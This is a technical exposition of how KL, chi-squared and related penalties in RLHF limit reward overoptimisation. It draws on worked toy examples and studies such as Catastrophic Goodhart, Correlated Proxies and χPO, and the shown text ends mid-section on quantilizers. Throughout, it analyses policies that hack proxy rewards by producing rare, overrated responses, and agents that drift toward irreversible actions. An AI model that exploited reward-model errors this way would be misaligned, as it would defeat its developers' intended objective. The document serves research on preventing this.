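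The penalty fails because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. A policy that wrote only the garbled string would multiply the string's probability by 10,000, for a KL divergence of log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats. At β = 1, its reward after the penalty would be 10 − 9.2 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the reference model. If the string were a million times rarer, the penalty would rise by only 13.8 points. In general, a response that is ten times rarer under the reference model needs only 2.3β more points of proxy reward to end up equally probable.

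The example's numbers are plausible. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. With their β of 0.1, a reward one standard deviation higher would also multiply a response's relative probability by e¹⁰.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The garbled string can never earn more than 10 points. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxy rewards with no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. Under the conditions below, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet are no better than the reference model in true reward.

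The main condition is that the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. This means that P(U > t), the chance that a response scores above t, falls more slowly than any exponential as t rises:

exp(a·t) · P(U > t) → ∞ for every a > 0

A normal distribution does not have this property. Distributions that decay like a power of t do.

The proof constructs the policies directly. Shift the rewards so that the reference model's average is zero, and choose a desired gain, c. Then pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, multiplying each of them by the same factor and shrinking the others to make room. These responses score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

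(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. Dividing by t therefore makes the KL penalty approach zero as the threshold t rises, while the gain stays at least c.

For example, suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, one in a hundred of the policy's responses scores above 1,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the divergence is about 0.0024 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of close to 10 nats at either threshold.

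The theorem also requires that the reference model's average proxy reward be finite, that adding a token have a deterministic result, and that the reward depend only on the finished text. Language models scored by a reward model satisfy the last two conditions, so any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some policy that generates one token at a time.

Finally, the true reward must have a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that when it does, a policy's average true reward cannot stay above the reference model's as its KL divergence from that model approaches zero. Without this condition, the rare responses that earn huge proxy rewards might also be hugely valuable. The theorem holds whether or not error and true reward are independent.

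The resulting policy nearly always gives the reference model's usual responses. A tiny fraction of its responses are garbage with enormous scores, and these account for the whole gain in average proxy reward.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that proxy reward and KL divergence may well both grow without limit, in which case true reward could grow too. They are more pessimistic about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues do by adjusting β. They argue that once average proxy reward is very high, a policy that must stay within a KL limit does better by giving up some quality than by exploiting the reward model less often. They support this with an informal toy model but don't prove it.

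With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the optimum also fails. The sum Z is infinite for every β, so no value of β gives the objective a maximum.

A model with a limited context length can write only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and no real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this objection, and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if its values are large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. The theorem is then an approximation whose accuracy depends on how high the scores go.

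Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe for the same reason. In the three-response example, capping the proxy reward at 2 would raise the best attainable true reward from 0.12 to about 0.64, at β ≈ 0.29. But a cap can introduce its own errors. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward ignored them.

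The shape of the reward's upper tail matters even when the reward is bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies how to choose among sampled answers, scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near 1. This definition differs from the one in the theorem and applies to each prompt separately, so the same reward model may warrant more caution on some prompts than on others.

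### Light tails and independent errors

The KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp((V + X)/β) shifts both means to 1/β. The policy's average proxy reward is 2/β, its average true reward is 1/β, and its KL divergence is 1/β². Lowering β always increases the average true reward, which again rises half as fast as the average proxy reward.

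Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed rewards in general, as long as the true reward has no upper limit, but it requires tails thinner than every exponential. For example, if the chance of an error above t falls like e⁻ᵗ and the true reward is still normal, Z is infinite for every β of 1 or less. As β falls towards 1, the average true reward approaches 1 but can't exceed it.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) found the corresponding pattern in 162 synthetic tests of best-of-n selection. With normally distributed errors, true reward kept rising up to n = 512. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levelled off. With errors from Student's t-distribution, which is heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell if the tails were heavy enough. Correlation between error and true reward shifted the fall and made it smaller but did not remove it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the t-distribution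 is still heavy-tailed, but true reward did not fall in the tests because the predicted decline lies far beyond n = 512, so an experiment of ordinary size can miss a heavy tail.

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward that follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The proxy has no error when V is below −1 or above 1. In between, it has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its error has a light tail. But the highest proxy scores now come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors, so selecting on the proxy can't push the average true reward much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but mediocre responses with V near 1 need less luck than the others, which puts the limit at 1.)

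The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, but the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous. The Llama texts matter most because the theorem concerns scores under the reference model.

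Sampling is a poor way to study very rare responses. The garbled string, at one response in 10,000, would turn up once or twice among 16,000 texts and look like an outlier. A string ten times rarer would probably not appear. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimiser designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored about 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward.

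This is good evidence that a KL penalty protects well against at least one kind of gibberish. A sequence of 133 nearly random tokens is so improbable that even the logarithm of its density ratio is large, and sampling from a policy would never produce it. Overrated responses that are rare but not astronomically so, like the garbled string at −9.2 nats, are more dangerous. Exploits such as padding an answer or repeating a phrase may incur an even smaller penalty. The search did not cover these exploits specifically, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger optimiser might find worse sequences.

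### Later tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on the theorem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but at a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

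They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores, with β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as the gold model. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but it mostly rose and levelled off under penalties based on Rényi divergences. These penalize large density ratios more heavily than the KL penalty does and are closely related to the chi-squared penalty.

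The experiment supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. Raising scores to the eighth power also makes most large rewards far bigger while the penalty's coefficient stays at 1, so the collapse may have happened partly because the penalty had become negligible. Zhang and colleagues did see the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead. The comparison between penalties has a similar weakness, because a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The same β therefore gives a stronger penalty, and the policy may simply have stayed closer to the reference model.

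Another experiment used unaltered reward scores. A policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for high-scoring token sequences, whether or not they made sense. The reward model saw only the response, not the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the policy's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. The policy's scores also developed a heavier upper tail than under the Rényi penalties. This shows that exploitation can produce extreme scores without any artificial transformation. However, those scores came from a policy already being trained to attack the reward model, while the theorem's condition concerns the reference model's responses.

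If the KL penalty mainly makes up for overrated responses, it should become unnecessary once the reward model stops overrating them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports this result. With an ordinary proxy reward, the policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the reward model was trained further to give deliberately cautious scores, the policy did better without the penalty. So the penalty helps with ordinary reward models, though it can't guarantee a good outcome, and it makes the policy worse when the scores are already trustworthy.

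### When the penalty becomes a bonus

The KL divergence is never negative, but it is an average, and the log-ratio of a single sampled response is negative when the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reference model does. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that subtracting β times a negative log-ratio adds to the reward.

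Suppose training has cut the garbled string's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Its log-ratio is then log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. With β = 1, the training reward for sampling the string is 12.3, higher than the reward model's mistaken score of 10.

Bonuses are a normal part of the penalty. In the optimal policy at β = 1, the ordinary answer has a log-ratio of −1.22, the better answer −0.22 and the garbled string +8.78. After the adjustment, all three score 1.22 points, so shifting probability among them would gain nothing. The bonus pulls a response back towards its reference probability, whatever its quality.

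Zhai and colleagues argue that a weak or negative penalty on low-quality responses causes overoptimisation, especially when the reward model overrates them. A negative penalty acts as a bonus, but it can't be the whole cause, because it shrinks to zero as the response returns to its reference probability and becomes a positive penalty above that. The garbled string's proxy reward of 10 raises its probability from 0.01% to 65%.

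Their observation does expose a more basic problem. The log-ratio measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how unfamiliar the response is. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The first time the policy samples the garbled string, it receives the full 10 points. A penalty based on the string's low probability in the reward data would apply from the first sample.

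Zhai and colleagues replace the log-ratio with its square, which is never negative. For the garbled string at a probability of 0.00001, the bonus of 2.3 becomes a penalty of 5.3. But the square penalizes the policy for making a bad response rarer as well as for making one more common. They therefore add a second penalty that depends on the reward model's uncertainty. They train five versions of the reward model, average their scores, and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation.

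On Reddit summaries, optimising a 1.3-billion-parameter policy for the average score alone still led to significant overoptimisation. Subtracting the uncertainty from that score eliminated the overoptimisation in tests with four random seeds, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the uncertainty term. The proxy reward ended up lower, perhaps because the policy explored fewer unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the term can be too cautious about good responses close to the training data.

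## The chi-squared penalty and the bound on reward error

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can't stop a policy from generating rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. The argument for using it starts from an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's responses.

### The change-of-measure bound

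Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward. Let D be the reward training distribution, and let w(x, y) be the probability of a prompt and response under fine-tuning divided by their probability under D. Multiplying by w turns an average over D into an average over the policy's responses, a step called a change of measure:

mean of e under the policy = mean of w · e under D

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. It follows that

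| mean of e under the policy | ≤ √(mean of w² under D) · √(mean of e² under D)

The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C, and the second is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Tang and colleagues prove this bound for the difference between the training objective under the proxy reward and under the true reward. Both objectives include the same KL penalty, so it cancels and only the reward error remains.

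The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the mean of (w − 1)² under D. Because w averages 1 under D, this equals the mean of w² minus 1, so C = √(1 + χ²). A policy that matches the reward training distribution has C = 1.

In the three-response example, suppose the reward training distribution is the reference model. The proxy is right about the two readable answers and 15 points too high on the garbled string, so its root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 · 15²) = 0.15. A policy that always writes the garbled string has a density ratio of 10,000 there and 0 elsewhere, so C = √(0.0001 · 10,000²) = 100. The bound is 100 · 0.15 = 15 points, which equals the true error.

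| Policy | C | Bound on mean error | Actual mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Always the better answer | 3.2 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Best-of-50 | 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 65 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Always the garbled string | 100 | 15 | 15 |

The bound is exact when w is proportional to e, meaning the policy has moved its probability precisely to where the reward model errs. For other policies, the bound can be very loose but may still be useful. For example, a policy that always gives the better answer has a proxy reward of 1, so the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.53.

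The bound needs three things:

- **The density ratio must exist.** If the policy can write text that has zero probability under D, the error on that text has no effect on the second factor, and no bound on the policy's error follows.
- **The mean square of the ratio must be finite.** For a softmax model with a limited response length it always is, but it can be huge. The earlier case of a mean square of 1.01 per token gives C = 12 after 500 tokens.
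- **The mean-square error under D must be finite, and someone must know it.** Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels don't usually reveal it.

The third is the hardest to satisfy in practice. A sample of 600 responses would probably miss the garbled string. The measured error would then be zero, and the bound would promise that the proxy is right about every policy. (Tang and colleagues also assume rewards between 0 and 1, but the inequality itself holds without that.)

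### Prompt shift and policy shift

The coverage coefficient includes changes in the prompts as well as the responses. For each prompt and response, w is the prompt ratio ρ(x)/ρ_label(x) times the response ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), where π_ref stands for whatever source wrote the labelled responses. If C(x) is the root mean square of the response ratio for a single prompt, then

C² = mean over labelling prompts of ( ρ(x)/ρ_label(x) )² · C(x)²

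Replacing C(x) with its largest value over all labelling prompts can only increase the right-hand side. This gives the earlier two-factor bound:

C ≤ C_prompt · max C(x)

The second factor depends on the worst prompt, so the product can be much larger than C. In the earlier programming example, C_prompt was 3.6. Suppose C(x) is 10 on programming prompts and 1 on all others. Then C is 35, and the product is 36. If C(x) is instead 1 on programming prompts and 10 on all others, C is only 6.2, but the product is still 36. Moving away from the labelled responses therefore increases C much more on the kinds of prompts that labellers rarely saw.

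### From correlation to a guaranteed improvement

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, bound the change in true reward directly. They compare the trained policy with a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Their measure of a proxy's quality is its correlation with the true reward over the base policy's responses. They call this correlation r and require it to be positive. (It is a single number, unlike the reward r(x, y).)

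They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. This is narrower than overoptimisation. In the three-response example, best-of-1,000 is well past the point where true reward peaks, but it isn't reward hacking because its true reward of 0.43 is still above the reference model's 0.10.

Write σ_proxy and σ_true for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and measure gains relative to the base policy's average. The theorem is

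true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as does the bound on reward error. Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, where their correlation is r. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy then leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, changing the policy can raise the mean of this remainder by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any further proxy gain must come from an increase in the true reward.

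Suppose r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 4. The subtracted term is √(0.36 · 4) = 1.2, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.2 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 1.6 would guarantee a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ² = 2, so the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee at this divergence is 1 standard deviation.

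Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest possible guarantee grows with r. The factor 1/r seems to imply that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee, but a lower correlation also increases the term inside the brackets.

Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising

proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

A perfectly correlated proxy would need no penalty. In the three-response example, r is about 0.88 and σ_proxy about 0.32, so λ is about 0.15. The resulting policy gives the better answer 97.6% of the time and the garbled string 2.4%. The theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.61 points, and it actually rises by 0.76.

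### What the guarantee depends on

Both rewards must have finite variance under the base policy. If they do, the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues described for the KL penalty cannot occur, because the proxy gain can't exceed σ_proxy · √χ². In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the KL divergence almost to zero but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 10 million. If the chance of a high score falls more slowly than 1/t², however, the variance is infinite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, for instance, the chi-squared divergence also approaches zero as the threshold rises, and the same failure occurs.

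The policy must also give zero probability to any text that has zero probability under the base policy, for the same reason as in the bound on reward error.

The correlation r has to be the true one over the base policy's responses, which is a demanding requirement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean-square error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation is at least 1 − ε. This result helps only if the reward model's training data resemble the base policy's responses, and the error is still as hard to measure as before. If a developer estimated r from 600 responses that didn't include the garbled string, the estimate would be exactly 1. The recommended λ would then be 0, and the policy would learn to write only the garbled string.

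Even when every premise holds, the theorem may not guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy makes the theorem's right-hand side positive. Maximising the right-hand side would then keep the policy safe by leaving it at the base policy.

### The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty

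It is simpler to penalise the divergence than its square root. For one prompt, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − (λ/2) · ( Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1 )

At the maximum, moving a little probability between two responses that the policy uses must leave J unchanged. The quantity r(y) − λ · π(y)/π_ref(y) therefore has the same value, ν, for all of them. Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ 0, (r(y) − ν)/λ }

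where ν makes the probabilities sum to one. If no response drops to zero, this simplifies to π_ref(y) · (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/λ), where r̄ is the reference model's average proxy reward. A response's density ratio now rises linearly with its reward, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially.

For the three-response example, r̄ = 0.1009, and the optimal policies are:

| λ | Ordinary | Better | Garbled | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
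|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 80.9% | 19.0% | 0.11% | 0.20 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 71.8% | 28.0% | 0.21% | 0.30 | 0.269 |
| 0.2 | 44.6% | 54.9% | 0.50% | 0.60 | 0.524 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.09 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 1.82 | 0.455 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 54.9% | 45.1% | 5.06 | −1.70 |

At λ = 1 the garbled string has a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 65% under the KL penalty at β = 1. The true reward peaks at about 0.94 near λ = 0.1, where the ordinary answer's probability reaches zero. The highest true reward under the KL penalty was 0.12, and the chi-squared penalty exceeds that for any λ from about 0.006 to about 4. The chi-squared penalty can still fail if λ is too small, and the policy writes only the garbled string once λ falls to 0.0009.

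The policy at λ = 0.1 is about 2.3 nats from the reference model, roughly as far as best-of-50, and its true reward is similar. The limit on the density ratio again matters more than the KL divergence, because it keeps the garbled string to only about 100 times its probability under the reference model.

The example favors the chi-squared penalty because its only reward error is on a very rare response and the better answer is fairly common. If the proxy instead gave the ordinary answer 2 points, the penalty would hardly discourage a policy from always writing that answer, because the policy's chi-squared divergence would be only 0.11. If a good answer were as rare as the garbled string, the penalty would restrict both equally.

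In training, the deduction for each sampled response is λ times its density ratio, even though the objective contains λ/2. The extra factor of 2 comes from differentiating the penalty, which sums the squares of the policy's probabilities.

### Tests on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on the AlpacaFarm preference dataset and used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, with five random seeds each, and took the median gold reward. At the best coefficients, the results were:

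| Policy | Gold reward, median ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |

Either penalty is far better than none. The gap between them is 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation across the KL seeds, so five seeds aren't enough to show that the chi-squared penalty gives a higher reward. Choosing the best coefficient by gold reward also requires information that a developer wouldn't have.

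The chi-squared runs were more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared their answers with the base policy's, they won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time, with a median of 52.8%. The KL runs had a median of 51.5%, but their win rates ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one seed ended in reward hacking. The best KL run was about as good as the best chi-squared run.

The clearest difference is in how carefully each coefficient has to be chosen:

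| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |

The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at only two, spanning a factor of about 3. A developer could make the KL runs stable by setting β to 0.08, but would get only about a quarter of the chi-squared penalty's best gain. The difference in range fits the formulas for the optimal policies, in which halving λ roughly doubles a favoured response's density ratio, while halving β squares it (apart from the normalising factor).

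These runs penalised the divergence and not its square root, so they don't test the coefficient in the theorem. The implementation also complicates the comparison. With w now for the density ratio to the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues added these terms for each sampled response directly to the training loss:

chi-squared: λ · (w + 1/w − 2)

KL: λ · (log w + 1/w − 1)

Both terms have the right average, but the gradient of a sampled term can differ from the gradient of the average. If the software differentiates the KL term for fixed samples, the average gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the base policy to the trained one. That divergence penalises the policy for neglecting the base policy's usual responses and does less to discourage rare ones. In the three-response example with a coefficient of 1, the policy would put 90% of the probability on the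 garbled string, compared with 65% under the usual KL penalty. The average gradient of the chi-squared term is the same gradient plus that of half the chi-squared divergence. The experiment may therefore show that adding a chi-squared penalty helps, without showing that it beats the usual KL penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the gold model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

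### Agents that take many steps

Unlike a chatbot that answers a single prompt, an agent that browses the web or administers a treatment changes the situation it faces next with each action. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem covers such agents by comparing occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps usually counting for less.

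The usual alternative compares the probabilities of actions in each state the policy visits and averages over steps. The two are equivalent for a single answer to a prompt. For the KL divergence, they are also equivalent if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial answer.

In other settings, a small change in behaviour can have large consequences. Suppose training raises a policy's chance of doing something irreversible from 0.1% to 1% per step. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance that the agent does it within 100 steps rises from 10% to 63%.

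Laidlaw and colleagues study penalties that are increasing functions of an f-divergence between action distributions, such as KL or chi-squared. For any such penalty, they prove that there is an environment where a policy can improve the penalised objective while its true reward falls below the base policy's. In their construction, the policy doubles the small chance of an irreversible move to a bad state. As the time horizon grows, the average divergence per step approaches zero, yet the policy's time in the bad state rises by a third.

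They tested this in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. They trained a separate network, a discriminator, to estimate the density ratio, because occupancy measures have no simple formula. The table gives median true rewards for the better of two occupancy versions (states alone, or states with actions). Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

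| Task | Base policy | Actions, chi-squared | Actions, KL | Occupancy, chi-squared | Occupancy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −10.24 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −74.8 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 7.07 |

In the insulin task, comparing occupancy measures mattered far more than the choice of divergence. The policies that stayed close in their actions gave slightly less insulin at each step, which over time moved glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared version had a large advantage only in the tomato world, and KL did better in the pandemic simulation.

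None of these agents was a language model, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter once developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. A penalty summed over the tokens an agent writes would not directly measure how unusual the resulting web pages, files or patient readings are.

### χPO: the penalty without a reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment algorithm. DPO starts from the formula for the KL optimum, which implies that a response's reward is β · log w plus a constant for the prompt, where w is now the policy's density ratio to the reference model. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant, and gives a loss that trains the policy directly on preference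 pairs:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log w(y⁺) − β · log w(y⁻) )

Their method, χPO, replaces log w with φ(w) = w + log w and clips the difference:

χPO loss = −log σ( clip[ β · φ(w(y⁺)) − β · φ(w(y⁻)) ] )

The clip limits the difference to between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward.

The new function corresponds to a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, so λ = β. The chi-squared part limits large density ratios, and the KL part keeps every response's probability above zero. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, and the response's reward then can't be recovered from the policy. In the example with chi-squared alone at λ = 0.1, the ordinary answer has zero probability, and the optimal policy would be the same if that answer's reward were −100 instead of 0. With both parts at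 λ = β = 0.05, the garbled string gets 1.9% probability and the true reward is about 0.89, a little below the best result for chi-squared alone.

The extra w has a large effect on preferred responses. Suppose R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, and that the rejected response keeps its reference probability. For the difference to reach the clip's limit of 2, χPO must make the preferred response about 37 times as probable as it is under the reference model. DPO would have to make it e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, times as probable. The χPO loss is flat beyond the limit, so the pair no longer affects training. The clip also applies to negative differences, so a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by more than the limit has no effect either.

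The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy, the comparator. With n preference pairs and a well-chosen β, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

V · exp(2R_max) · √( C² · log(N/δ) / n )

Here C is the comparator's coverage coefficient, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and V bounds the reward differences that those policies can imply. The number of pairs needed is therefore proportional to C². In the three-response example, C² is about 10 for a policy that always gives the better answer and 10,000 for one that always writes the garbled string. χPO can compete with the first policy even when there is too little data to judge the second. The number of pairs DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training can choose.

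Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, whatever the value of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. To halve the shortfall, χPO would require four times as many pairs, while DPO would require the square of the original number.

The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote the labelled responses. If another model wrote them, C measures distance from the wrong distribution. The theorem also assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training can reach the optimal policy. If either assumption fails, minimising the loss perfectly can still give the wrong policy. The implied rewards must also have a limited range, because V would otherwise be infinite. The clip enforces this range in the loss.

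The numbers in the guarantee are hardly usable in practice. Because of the factor exp(2R_max), the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to exp(4R_max), a factor of about 55 for R_max = 1 and nearly 500 million for R_max = 5. The best β also depends on the comparator's coverage, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A default choice of β works for all comparators at once, but the bound on the shortfall then has C² in place of C.

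Their experiments, which they call preliminary, used summaries of Reddit posts and three random seeds. The win rates were:

| Passes through the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

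χPO and DPO are indistinguishable at DPO's usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05. χPO degrades much less than DPO with longer training or a smaller β, though its win rate still drops by 8.5 percentage points between one and four passes at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because it adds the chi-squared penalty to the same KL penalty. As with the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, there is stronger evidence for greater tolerance of poor settings than for better peak performance.

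### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio over the reference model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops a theory of penalties for the whole family, which also includes total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Experiments that found benefits from alternatives to KL partly motivated the work.

Some alternatives to KL are also weaker than KL on rare responses. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, can't exceed 1. So with a coefficient of 1, a policy that always wrote the garbled string would lose at most 1 of its 10 points, however rare the string was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit too. To protect against reward errors on rare responses, a penalty has to rise quickly with the density ratio.

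Other methods have since combined KL and chi-squared. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) does so, with the same function w + log w, to extend DPO to data in which responses have ratings as well as preference labels. The KL part again lets the method be written in terms of the policy.

The Rényi penalties that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested are related to chi-squared but can behave quite differently. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), or twice the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. If a policy writes the garbled string 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model, its Rényi divergence is 0.68 nats, nearly 20 times its KL divergence. For a policy that always writes the string, both are 9.2 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is 9,999. At the same coefficient, a Rényi penalty therefore discourages occasional exploitation much more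 strongly than KL does, but penalizes constant exploitation no more.

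## Cutting off unsupported tokens and capping the ratio

KL and chi-squared penalties discourage rare responses, but a large enough error in the proxy reward can outweigh the penalty. A hard limit holds however large the error is. A ratio cap limits how much more probable training can make any response. A support cut-off rules out some tokens or responses completely and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. Ratio caps come from work on agents that optimise a flawed goal, and support cut-offs come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions.

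### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the ratio cap in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-scoring action that the distribution can produce.

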